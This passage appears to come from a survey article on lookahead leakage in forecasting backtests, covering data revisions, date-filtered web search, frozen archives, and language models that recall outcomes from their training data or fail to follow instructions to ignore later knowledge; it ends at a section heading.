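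McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), of the Conference Board, disputed this in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*. They attribute most changes of components to better data, discontinued series and new research, though they concede that they can't rule out selection for past fit. They collected 407 monthly vintages of the index, from December 1968 to October 2002, and used them to predict growth in the coincident index, a broader measure of current activity that combines industrial production, employment, income and sales. Across 36 versions of the forecasting model, adding the revised index cut the mean squared error by 34 percent on average, while adding the index as published cut it by 8 percent. The index as published made the forecasts worse in only three versions.

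In the Conference Board's own test, therefore, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappears. Whether the index helped at all is still disputed. McGuckin and Ozyildirim reproduced the negative result with Diebold and Rudebusch's model, so they attribute it to that model, which predicted monthly levels and changes instead of growth over several months.

Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, repeated both tests on vintages from 1989 to 2009 and reached the opposite conclusion on each. The index lowered the mean squared error for industrial production by 10 to 15 percent but did not improve forecasts of the coincident index. They also objected to a later version of the Conference Board's test because, like the 2003 one, it gave the models revised past values of the coincident index and let the period being forecast overlap with the input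 data. A "one-month-ahead" forecast of nine-month growth, for instance, could use data from eight of the nine months. The index probably carries some advance information about output, but much less than its revised history suggests.

The Conference Board still recalculates past values of the index. In January 2012 it replaced the money supply component with a new credit index and applied the change back to 1990. Anybody who downloads the index now gets values for the 1990s that exclude the money supply, which people relied on as a component at the time.

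### When the original data do better

Revised data don't always make a forecasting model look better. Meese and Rogoff had found that standard economic models could not beat a no-change forecast of exchange rates, but Mark (1995) reported beating it at long horizons. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2001), in *Exchange Rate Forecasting*, repeated Mark's test on dozens of vintages of an OECD database. For the German mark and the yen, the favourable evidence appeared only in vintages from a two-year window around the one Mark had used. Changes in the sample period explain part of this, because each later vintage also adds new months. Data revisions eventually removed about a third of the model's advantage over the no-change forecast.

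They also found that the models consistently forecast better with the originally published data than with fully revised data. A plausible reason is that the currency moved as traders reacted to the figures published at the time.

Revised data can therefore make a forecast look better or worse in a backtest, depending on how the revision came about. If somebody rebuilt a series with the outcome in view, as may have happened with the leading index, the revised data will tend to make the forecast look better. If the revision corrects an old figure on which people had already acted, it can make the forecast look worse. A tester usually can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, so the only reliable check is to run the test on both the original and the revised data.

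### Accounts, epidemics and weather

#### Restated company accounts

Companies correct their accounts too. Enron, the American energy company, reported a net income of $893 million for 1999. On 8 November 2001, less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy, it restated its results for 1997 to 2000. The restatement cut the 1999 figure by about $250 million and the four years' total profit by nearly $600 million, or more than a fifth.

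A stock-picking rule that avoids companies with high price-to-earnings ratios might be backtested as of mid-2000 on a database that keeps only the latest earnings figure for each year. Enron's restated earnings make its ratio nearly 40 percent higher than the one investors could calculate at the time, so the rule is more likely to reject the company. If it does, the rule will appear to have avoided a fraud that the published accounts concealed.

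A company whose financial year ends in December publishes its annual accounts weeks or months later, so researchers often use a fixed lag. Fama and French's 1992 study of stock returns, for example, did not use a year's accounts until the following July. A lag like this prevents the use of unpublished accounts, but the data may still include later restatements.

#### Late case reports

In epidemiology the latest figures are usually too low because clinics and laboratories report late. Health agencies add the late reports to the weeks in which the cases belong, a process epidemiologists call backfill. Suppose a disease causes 1,000 new cases every week. The agency has 60 percent of the reports at the end of the week, 80 percent a week later, 95 percent after two weeks and all of them after three.

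| Week | Count at the end of week 10 | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 600 | 1,000 |

A simple model assumes that next week's percentage change will match the latest one. At the end of week 10, it multiplies 600 by 600/800 and forecasts 450 cases. Run on the final counts, the same model forecasts 1,000, which is exactly right. A backtest on final data would therefore show no error, even though the live forecast was 550 cases too low.

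Such a backtest would also make a better model look worse. A forecaster who knows that first counts are usually 60 percent complete can divide 600 by 0.6 to recover the true figure of 1,000, but the same correction would inflate final counts, which are already complete. Estimating the 60 percent requires old vintages of the data. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University archives successive versions of US disease data for this purpose, and users can request the figures as they stood on a chosen date.

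#### Reconstructed weather

Weather forecasts start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Machine-learning weather models usually train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by running one modern system over decades of old observations. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which processes observations in twelve-hour blocks starting at 09:00 and 21:00 Universal Time. ERA5's estimate for midnight therefore uses observations made up to nine hours later.

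A backtest that starts a one-day forecast from ERA5 at midnight uses observations made up to nine hours after the forecast begins. Comparing its score with that of a forecast centre, which issued its forecasts without those observations, would be unfair. To address this, Google DeepMind started forecasts from its weather model, GraphCast, at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 includes observations from only the next three hours, about as far ahead as the European Centre's own operational starting estimates. The extra observations matter most at short horizons. A live system couldn't start from ERA5, because even the preliminary version appears about five days late.

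### Point-in-time databases

A point-in-time database avoids these errors by storing both the period each figure describes and the day the figure became public. A revision adds a new row and leaves the old one in place. Given an as-of date, the database returns the latest row for each period published on or before that date. For example, a request for growth in the first quarter of 1977 as known on 1 January 1979 returns 7.3 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs such an archive for economic statistics, called ALFRED, and commercial vendors sell similar ones for company accounts.

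Publication dates can be hard to establish. Croushore and Stark found that old reports often gave revised figures without saying when they had become available. They left a figure out until they were sure the public had it, so an error is more likely to deprive a model of information it should have had than to give it information too early. Their archive also has gaps, especially in the money supply. It holds one snapshot per quarter, so a test dated 10 May must use the February vintage, because the 15 May vintage might contain figures published after the test date.

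An archive that a vendor began recently has no vintages from before the vendor started recording. If the vendor filled in the earlier years from current sources, those years contain revised figures. The database may also leave out firms that later failed, which can bias the sample even if every figure is correctly dated.

Even with correct vintages, the design of the model can still rely on hindsight. In one of their tests, McGuckin and Ozyildirim rebuilt the leading index for every month from 1989 to 2002, using only data available in that month. But the list of ten components dated from 1996, so the first seven years of the test used a list that did not yet exist. Over the full period, this index cut the mean squared error of the forecasts by about 12 percent. An index built from the same data with the 1989 list made the forecasts slightly worse on average.

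Most of these archives hold only numbers. A system that reads news needs dated text, and publishers can edit a web page years later without changing the date at the top.

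## Searching the past with today's search engines

Forecasting systems built on language models usually search the web before they answer, because the most useful news is often newer than the model's training text. In a backtest, every search has to run on the web as it stood on the as-of date, but no complete archive of its past versions exists.

Most testers have relied on the date filter of an ordinary search engine. Adding "before:2026-03-01" to a Google query restricts the results to pages that Google dates before 1 March. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, explain that an engine estimates a single date for each web address from some combination of when the page was created, when the engine first indexed it and what dates appear in the text. The filter checks only that date, and anyone who then opens the page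 gets its current contents.

### New information at old addresses

Some pages are updated regularly, so a date filter can return a page that contains information from after the as-of date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib and colleagues describe a question with an as-of date of 11 November 2021, which asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter returned a database of North Korean missile launches that went online in 2017, but its editors kept adding launches through 2023. Yahoo Finance's page of past Apple share prices has the same problem. Its address is old, but its table runs up to the present, so it can contain the price that a question asks about.

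Later information can also appear on the page around an unchanged article. For the missile question, the filter returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but a list of related articles beside it included one about a launch in December 2023.

A tester could check the dates printed on the pages, but these can be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question asked in November 2021 about whether another country would join before 2024. The dates in search results can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

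Sometimes an omission reveals the outcome. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentions no war, so a reader can infer that there wasn't one.

### Ranking by what became important later

Even if every page had the right date and had never been edited, the search results would still depend on how today's engine ranks pages. Google ranks pages from 2018 with its current program, so pages that became important later may rank higher than they would have at the time.

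Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The results for this very large city prominently featured its Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned a wrongly dated page, followed by an article about the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president. That date became strongly linked to the subject in 2021, when rioters attacked the Capitol as Congress counted the electoral votes. A search for "October 7" limited to before 2022 returned results about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" with the same limit gave ordinary results about the date. A search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 returned, among the top five results, a fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then an unknown 14-year-old footballer.

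Today's search engine can leak later information through its ranking, even though most of the pages it returns may be genuine and correctly dated. For example, if a forecaster tested as of 2018 searches for Wuhan and finds a virology laboratory near the top of the results, that is a hint about 2020. The evidence is only suggestive, since nobody can run the 2018 engine for comparison, and Paleka and colleagues present this kind of leak as a strong hypothesis.

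One suggested repair is a simple search program that only compares the words in the query with the words in each document, so it contains no information about later events. Another is an older embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. A model whose training ended in 2020 cannot have learned what "jan 6" came to mean. Both repairs may miss much of the useful material that a modern search engine would find.

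### How often date filters leak

El Lahib and colleagues measured the problem on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The as-of date was the day each question opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the researchers used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages per question. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 questions. They examined 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo.

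Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each page with the question, its answer and the as-of date, and scored the leakage from 0 to 4. For example, the question might be whether a country will ratify a treaty by 2024, with an as-of date in 2021.

- **0:** The page contains no later information, or only something irrelevant such as a 2024 copyright notice.
- **1:** The later information is on the topic but doesn't help, such as a new name for one of the treaty's committees.
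- **2:** The page gives a weak hint, such as news that the country joined a related initiative.
- **3:** The page gives a major clue, such as a ratification bill in the country's parliament. A telling omission can score at most 3.
- **4:** The page reveals the answer.

To check the scores, two people rated 134 of the pages. The model's score matched theirs 76.1 percent of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85, so most disagreements were by a single step.

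| Share of questions with at least one page that scored | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more (major leakage) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 (direct answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These shares apply to a pool of about 100 pages per question, so a forecaster that reads only five or ten would run into a leak less often. About a third of all pages contained some information from after the as-of date, whether or not it helped answer the question. On Google, the proportion fell from 46 percent for as-of dates in 2021 and 2022 to 27 percent for 2025, probably because older pages had had more time to change.

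The researchers also tested how much leaked pages improve a forecast. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff, using different sets of pages from the Google search.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information (score 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
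| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Pages with strong leaks cut the Brier score by more than half. The model did slightly worse when given only the pages that revealed the answer, perhaps because other pages helped it avoid misreading a single source.

This experiment overstates the effect on a typical backtest. El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions because Google had returned at least one page with the answer, and they gave the model only the leaking pages, without the clean ones a real search would also return. If the same improvement of 0.134 applied to the 41 percent of questions with a direct answer, and the other questions gained nothing, the average score would improve by about 0.05. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times. The study could also understate leakage, because the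 model received only selected passages from long pages and may have missed leaks in the rest.

### Screening live pages

One fix is to keep searching the live web and have another language model remove pages that contain later information. Chai and colleagues built such a filter, which removes any search result that carries a date after the as-of date or reveals the answer. They tested five models on 61 questions, with and without the filter. It lowered scores by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. GLM-5's score, for example, fell from 67 to 31.

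The filter has to be given the answer in order to recognise it, and this can bias the evidence that remains. Suppose seven newspapers predict a home win before a match and three predict an away win, and the home team wins. If the filter removes four of the seven correct predictions because they point to the answer, the forecaster sees an even split, when the real split before the match was seven to three. The drop in scores after filtering could therefore be due to the loss of legitimate evidence as well as the removal of leaks.

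Paleka and colleagues point out that deleting pages can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. For example, an article from March might report that a merger will probably fail. If the merger goes through in June and the publisher updates the page, the filter deletes it. A forecaster in March would have read the original article and been misled, but a forecaster in the backtest doesn't see that article.

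*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combined a date limit with a filter model. It used 300 multiple-choice questions that resolved between March and September 2026, and set the as-of date for each to the day before it resolved. For every search result, the filter model received only the result and the as-of date, not the question or the answer, and had to drop the result if in doubt.

They then ran four models under three conditions: no search, search with only the date limit, and search with both the date limit and the filter. GLM-5 scored 45 points out of 100 without search, 72 with the date limit alone and 56 with both. Across the four models, the filter lowered scores by 12.7 to 16.4 points. The scores of all 27 model configurations in the main benchmark spanned only 11 points, so the choice of filter can matter more than the choice of model.

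Some of that drop comes from losing legitimate evidence, because the filter kept only 40 to 43 percent of the results. Its instructions were to remove any mention of a later event, including published schedules and speculation that a forecaster could have read at the time. It also made mistakes. On a question about the 2026 Hugo Awards for science fiction, it removed a page from September 2025 because it judged the page to be later than the as-of date in April 2026.

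Ma and colleagues had another model check 10,000 retained results for leaks that the filter had missed. It flagged 137 (1.37 percent) as containing later facts, and human reviewers confirmed all of them. The reviewers found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had passed, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent among passed results, or some 30 more leaks. The four models received roughly seven filtered results per attempt, so at a rate of 1.37 percent, about one attempt in eleven would include at least one leak if leaks were spread evenly.

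Filtering search results by date doesn't help if the question itself has the wrong date. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix and had a recorded resolution date of 8 June. The as-of date was set to the day before, 7 June, but a news report named the three drivers that same day. One configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts, while another didn't search and failed every time. The as-of date has to precede the first public report of the outcome, which may be earlier than the official resolution.

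### Frozen archives

A tester can avoid having to judge live pages by searching a frozen archive, a fixed collection of dated documents. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) provides hundreds of resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of stored web pages. FutureSearch, the company that runs the benchmark, collects the pages before the questions resolve. By the summer of 2026, the benchmark's third edition had 2,386 questions.

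The stored pages cannot change, but the original search tool ranked them with a live engine. It sent each query to Google and dropped every result that was not in the archive. A page that later events made prominent could therefore rise to the top, as the developers acknowledge. The same query could also return different results on different days. These leaks are probably much smaller than those from a page that states the answer, but the archive alone doesn't prevent them. Such an archive also has to be planned in advance, and a forecaster cannot find anything its builders didn't collect.

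*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search engines with an archive built from monthly copies of Reddit, a discussion website. The archive holds 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 forums, dated from January 2024 to January 2026, and stores the exact time of each one. Whenever the forecasting model searches, the database query includes a condition that documents must be older than the as-of date, which the model cannot relax.

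The embedding model that ranks the posts was published in 2025. With an as-of date in 2024, it could favour posts that later events made important, but most of the tests used an as-of date of 31 January 2026, when the model already existed. A small leak may remain because the archive leaves out documents with a voting score below 5, and some of those votes may have come after the as-of date.

Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 216 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Access to the archive lowered the Brier score of eight of them. Qwen3-32B had the best result, with its score falling from 0.234 to 0.179. The score of the ninth, a small reasoning model, rose from 0.256 to 0.318, perhaps because its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

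Searching helped most on questions about sports and awards, which Reddit users discussed in detail beforehand. It hurt on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart. The answer was nearly always no, which models without search tended to predict. Models with search found fans' enthusiasm and treated it as evidence for yes. The average gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because Ye and colleagues kept only markets whose outcome had strong support in earlier Reddit posts.

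### Combining an archive with the live web

A news or Reddit archive lacks many of the pages that a forecaster would consult, such as company announcements. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) therefore combines an archive with screened live pages. Its 287 questions share an as-of date of 1 July 2026. The archive contains 20.1 million news pages crawled before that date and the last earlier version of each of 684 Wikipedia articles. A search program ranks the documents by matching words, using word statistics from the archive alone, much as Paleka and colleagues had recommended.

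For live pages, another language model judges whether the text was public before the as-of date, without receiving the question or the answer. It withheld 16 percent of the 302,561 pages it reviewed. The *OracleProto* filter removed more than half of its results, partly because it rejected schedules and predictions, which this reviewer allows if they were published before the as-of date. When Wang and colleagues had the model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it made the same decision on 95.7 percent of them. Only 14 pages that had passed the first review turned out to contain later information.

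They tested eight models with no search, with the archive, with screened live pages, and with both. Every kind of search improved every model's accuracy. Converted to Brier scores, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's results were 0.214 without search, 0.183 with the archive, 0.172 with screened pages and 0.176 with both. On average, the archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain from using both, so most of the improvement can't have come from pages that slipped past the reviewer.

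The comparison also gives a rough upper limit on how much any remaining leakage improved the scores. No model's Brier score was more than about 0.012 better with screened live pages than with the archive. Leaks could have helped more than that only if the live pages were otherwise less useful than the archive, which seems unlikely. The live web helped most on technology, health and culture, where the decisive information is often on the website of a company or regulator.

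Without search, the best of the eight models scored 0.202, only modestly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that none of the models had learned the outcomes during training, a leak that no archive could have prevented.

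## Language models that were trained on the outcomes

Even when the archive is frozen, a language model whose training text runs past the as-of date may have been trained on the outcome. Hindsight bias is a similar difficulty for people who look back on events.

In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. The others also read a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. Those who read only the description gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Across all the events, reading an outcome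 raised the probability students gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then had another 80 students read an ending but answer as if they hadn't known it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had read no ending. Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failed ones. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who had learned an outcome lowered their estimate from 58.9 to 49.2 percent when told to answer as they would have before the event. People can sometimes correct for hindsight, but a tester can't rely on it. According to FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs*, this is why nobody backtests human traders and firms judge them on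 the returns they go on to earn.

### How an outcome gets into the weights

Training adjusts the numbers in a language model, called its weights, so that the model better predicts the next word in its training text. If that text includes reports that the US economy grew by 2.0 percent in the first quarter of 2026, training makes "2.0" a more likely continuation wherever the subject comes up. This can happen even if the forecasting question never appears in the text. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that models learn from accounts written after an event as well as from news of the time.

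Training on the outcomes can affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of asking a model whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might answer "optimistic", but one that has also trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis might answer "negative". The later information comes from the model's training, even though the article is genuine and correctly dated.

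Lopez-Lira and colleagues let θ be the weights after training on all the text, and θ(*t*) the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to the as-of date *t*. A valid backtest needs the answer from θ(*t*), but the tester has only θ. A correct answer from θ could come from skill or from memory. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may know the outcome but imitate somebody who doesn't. The paper proves that no set of answers from θ, whatever the instructions, determines what θ(*t*) would have answered.

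The proof makes no assumption about which explanation is more likely. A tester who assumes more, for instance that questions from before and after the training cutoff are equally hard, can still estimate how large the leak typically is.

### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a stated training cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for the value of an economic or market series on a given date and gave it no other information. For growth, inflation and some other series, they asked for the first published estimate. The table gives the average size of the error.

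| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |

The later samples are small, with six quarters of GDP growth and 17 months of unemployment. The unemployment error of 0.26 points is also weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the rate moves slowly and a guess near the last known value will be close. When asked whether unemployment was above 4 percent, the model was right 99 percent of the time for dates before the cutoff and 53 percent of the time for dates after it.

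A model can make small errors without remembering the outcomes. When the researchers also supplied the S&P 500's two previous closing values, the average error was 0.50 percent before the cutoff and 0.64 percent after it. The index rarely moves far in a day, so yesterday's value is usually close to today's. The direction of the change is more informative, and GPT-4o got it right 81 percent of the time before the cutoff and 54 percent after.

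Recall was best for recent and prominent data. The model reproduced monthly changes in US jobs almost exactly for the nine years before the cutoff, but its average error over the full period since 1990 was 66 percent. For month-end share prices, the average error was 0.4 percent for Meta, tested from 2012, and 36 percent for Apple, tested from 1990. Giving the model the previous two months' prices cut Apple's error to 6 percent, though some of that gain comes simply from having a recent price. A failed query doesn't prove that a value is missing from the weights, since another wording might retrieve it.

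The model could also date a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* when given them without their date. For headlines from before the cutoff, it named the right month and year 90 percent of the time and the exact day 47 percent of the time. For headlines from after the cutoff, those rates fell to 21 percent and 8 percent. Even 8 percent is far better than chance over 17 months. Some headlines may refer to scheduled events, or the training data may have included a little text from after the cutoff.

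#### Hiding names and dates

Some researchers try to prevent recall by removing names, dates and numbers from a text, called masking, so that the model can't connect it with events in its training data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of earnings calls. From one masked statement, GPT-4o correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66 percent of calls by large companies, and in 31 percent of calls by small ones.

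To recall an outcome, a model has to work out the date of the text as well as the company. GPT-4o identified the right quarter and year for 93 percent of Apple's calls but only 1 percent of Microsoft's. A model may be able to recognise a company without remembering the particular text. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, the model named it 21 percent of the time for headlines from before the cutoff and 29 percent for later ones.

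Masking works better on short texts. Given one masked headline at a time, the model correctly named the company 7.5 percent of the time for the largest tenth of companies, compared with 1.4 percent for random guessing among them. On headlines from after the cutoff, its accuracy was close to chance. Even when a model can't name the company, it may still draw on what it learned about the industry or the economy in that period.

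### Economic data recalled with later revisions

Researchers at the Federal Reserve examined the errors in a model's recall to see whether they contained later information. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose stated cutoff was April 2024, for quarterly values of four US series since the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. These are the root-mean-squared errors against the latest revised data, in percentage points:

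| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

More text exists about recent decades, but the economy was also calmer then, which makes any estimate more accurate. For GDP and industrial production, the model tracked booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. It did better on first estimates of GDP growth, with an error of 0.55 points for the 2010s, about half of GDPNow's average error in live use. Even imprecise recall can therefore be more accurate than a real forecast.

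The model also mixed first estimates with later revisions. When Crane and colleagues asked for the first estimate of GDP growth, its answers were on average like a blend of 66 percent first estimate and 34 percent revised figure. If growth was first published as 2.0 percent and later revised to 3.0, the model would tend to answer about 2.3. When they asked for the revised figure, the blend was 59 percent revised and 41 percent first estimate. A backtest of such a model therefore uses partly revised data, even if every document in the test is from the right vintage.

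Crane and colleagues then looked for contamination by later quarters. They told the model not to use data from after the quarter it was recalling, and compared its error with the next quarter's surprise, the gap between published growth and what professional forecasters had expected. An estimate that uses no later data should be unrelated to that surprise. A simple comparison found no relationship, but after they controlled for current, past and expected growth, each additional point of surprise was associated with a recalled figure 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989 and 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020. They found no significant link over the full period including 2020, and they call the evidence preliminary.

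Finally, they asked the model which month's data were the latest available on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, for 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2 percent of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named data that had not yet been released. These mistakes were often understandable. For example, the December 2014 jobs report came out unusually late, on 9 January 2015, and the model placed it a week earlier. The model missed data that were already out more often than it named unreleased data. Telling it to be less cautious helped for construction spending but led to more premature answers for consumer prices.

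### Telling a model to forget

A simple remedy is to instruct the model to use only information from before the as-of date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. When they put the instruction only in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's message, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5 percent for 97.6 percent of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 percent of later ones. When they repeated the instruction in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69 percent of the rest. The repeated instruction had some effect, but it left the tester with no forecasts to score for those 38 quarters.

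Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried the same remedy with nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before all nine models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had resolved. If the models could do this, they should score about equally well on both groups.

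The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap in Brier scores between the two groups. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Differences in question difficulty can't explain much of the remaining gap, because human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones.

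A comparison of two models on the same questions supports this. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21.

Written reasoning that mentions no later events is little assurance that a forecast is free of leaks. Li and colleagues had another model check the reasoning, and it found no reference to later events in 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' answers. Yet the gap for these models, when they wrote out their reasoning, was 0.097. Some leaks were explicit. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent and cited ratification votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

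#### Where the instruction partly works

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars much more heavily.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, found that the effect of telling a model to assume an earlier cutoff also depends on the kind of knowledge tested. They gave DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o three sets of questions with this instruction. For the factual and counterfactual sets, the model had to switch from the present-day answer to the one that fitted the earlier date. For the word-meaning set, its definition had to move closer to the old meaning.

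| Set | Questions | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In what year will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed the games to 2021. The instruction therefore works fairly well when the question asks directly for the fact the model is meant to ignore, and badly when that fact only influences the answer. Most forecasting questions are of the second kind, since a later event can change a probability without being mentioned in the question.

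Reasoning models did much better on the counterfactual set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 percent of the questions and OpenAI's o3 on about 51 percent, against 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 17 percent for GPT-4o. These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A model that reasons at length can work out that the Olympics normally take place every four years and choose 2020 from two options. Producing the probability that a model without the later information would have given is harder, and Gao and colleagues did not test for that.

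### Testing only after the training cutoff

The more common defence is to test only on events after the model's stated training cutoff. This is much safer, but the stated date is approximate. Paleka and colleagues explain that developers publish it to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model was trained on nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of general text. Developers then fine-tune the model on material that may be more recent, such as people's ratings of its answers.

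The system prompt can also contain facts from after the model's training cutoff. The one for Anthropic's Claude website reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. A tester who uses a model through a consumer website may give it such facts without realising.

Paleka and colleagues also found a possible leak in the weights of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023. When they asked the model when President Biden had met China's President Xi that year, it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they changed the system prompt to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was announced only on 8 November. But Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a possible November visit in October and the model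 could have guessed the date.

#### Measuring where knowledge ends

A tester can instead measure when a model's knowledge ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a given source ends. This date is often very different from the reported cutoff, partly because new copies of the web contain many old pages. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and used a statistical method to find the dates at which their scores dropped.

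| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates at which scores dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |

Several models had more than one drop, possibly because they were trained in separate stages. Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace measuring it. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021. Published lists of cutoffs also differ, with Li and colleagues giving June 2024 for gpt-oss-120b.

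A drop before the stated cutoff is reassuring for a backtest, but it doesn't make the earlier date safe. The model's knowledge becomes thin there, but its weights may still contain a few well-known later outcomes. Grok-4's second drop suggests that it had some knowledge of the weeks after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o's drop matches its stated date, but it refused 99 percent of the later questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge. The same version of GPT-4o produced the date of the Biden–Xi meeting.

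#### The release date as a safer bound

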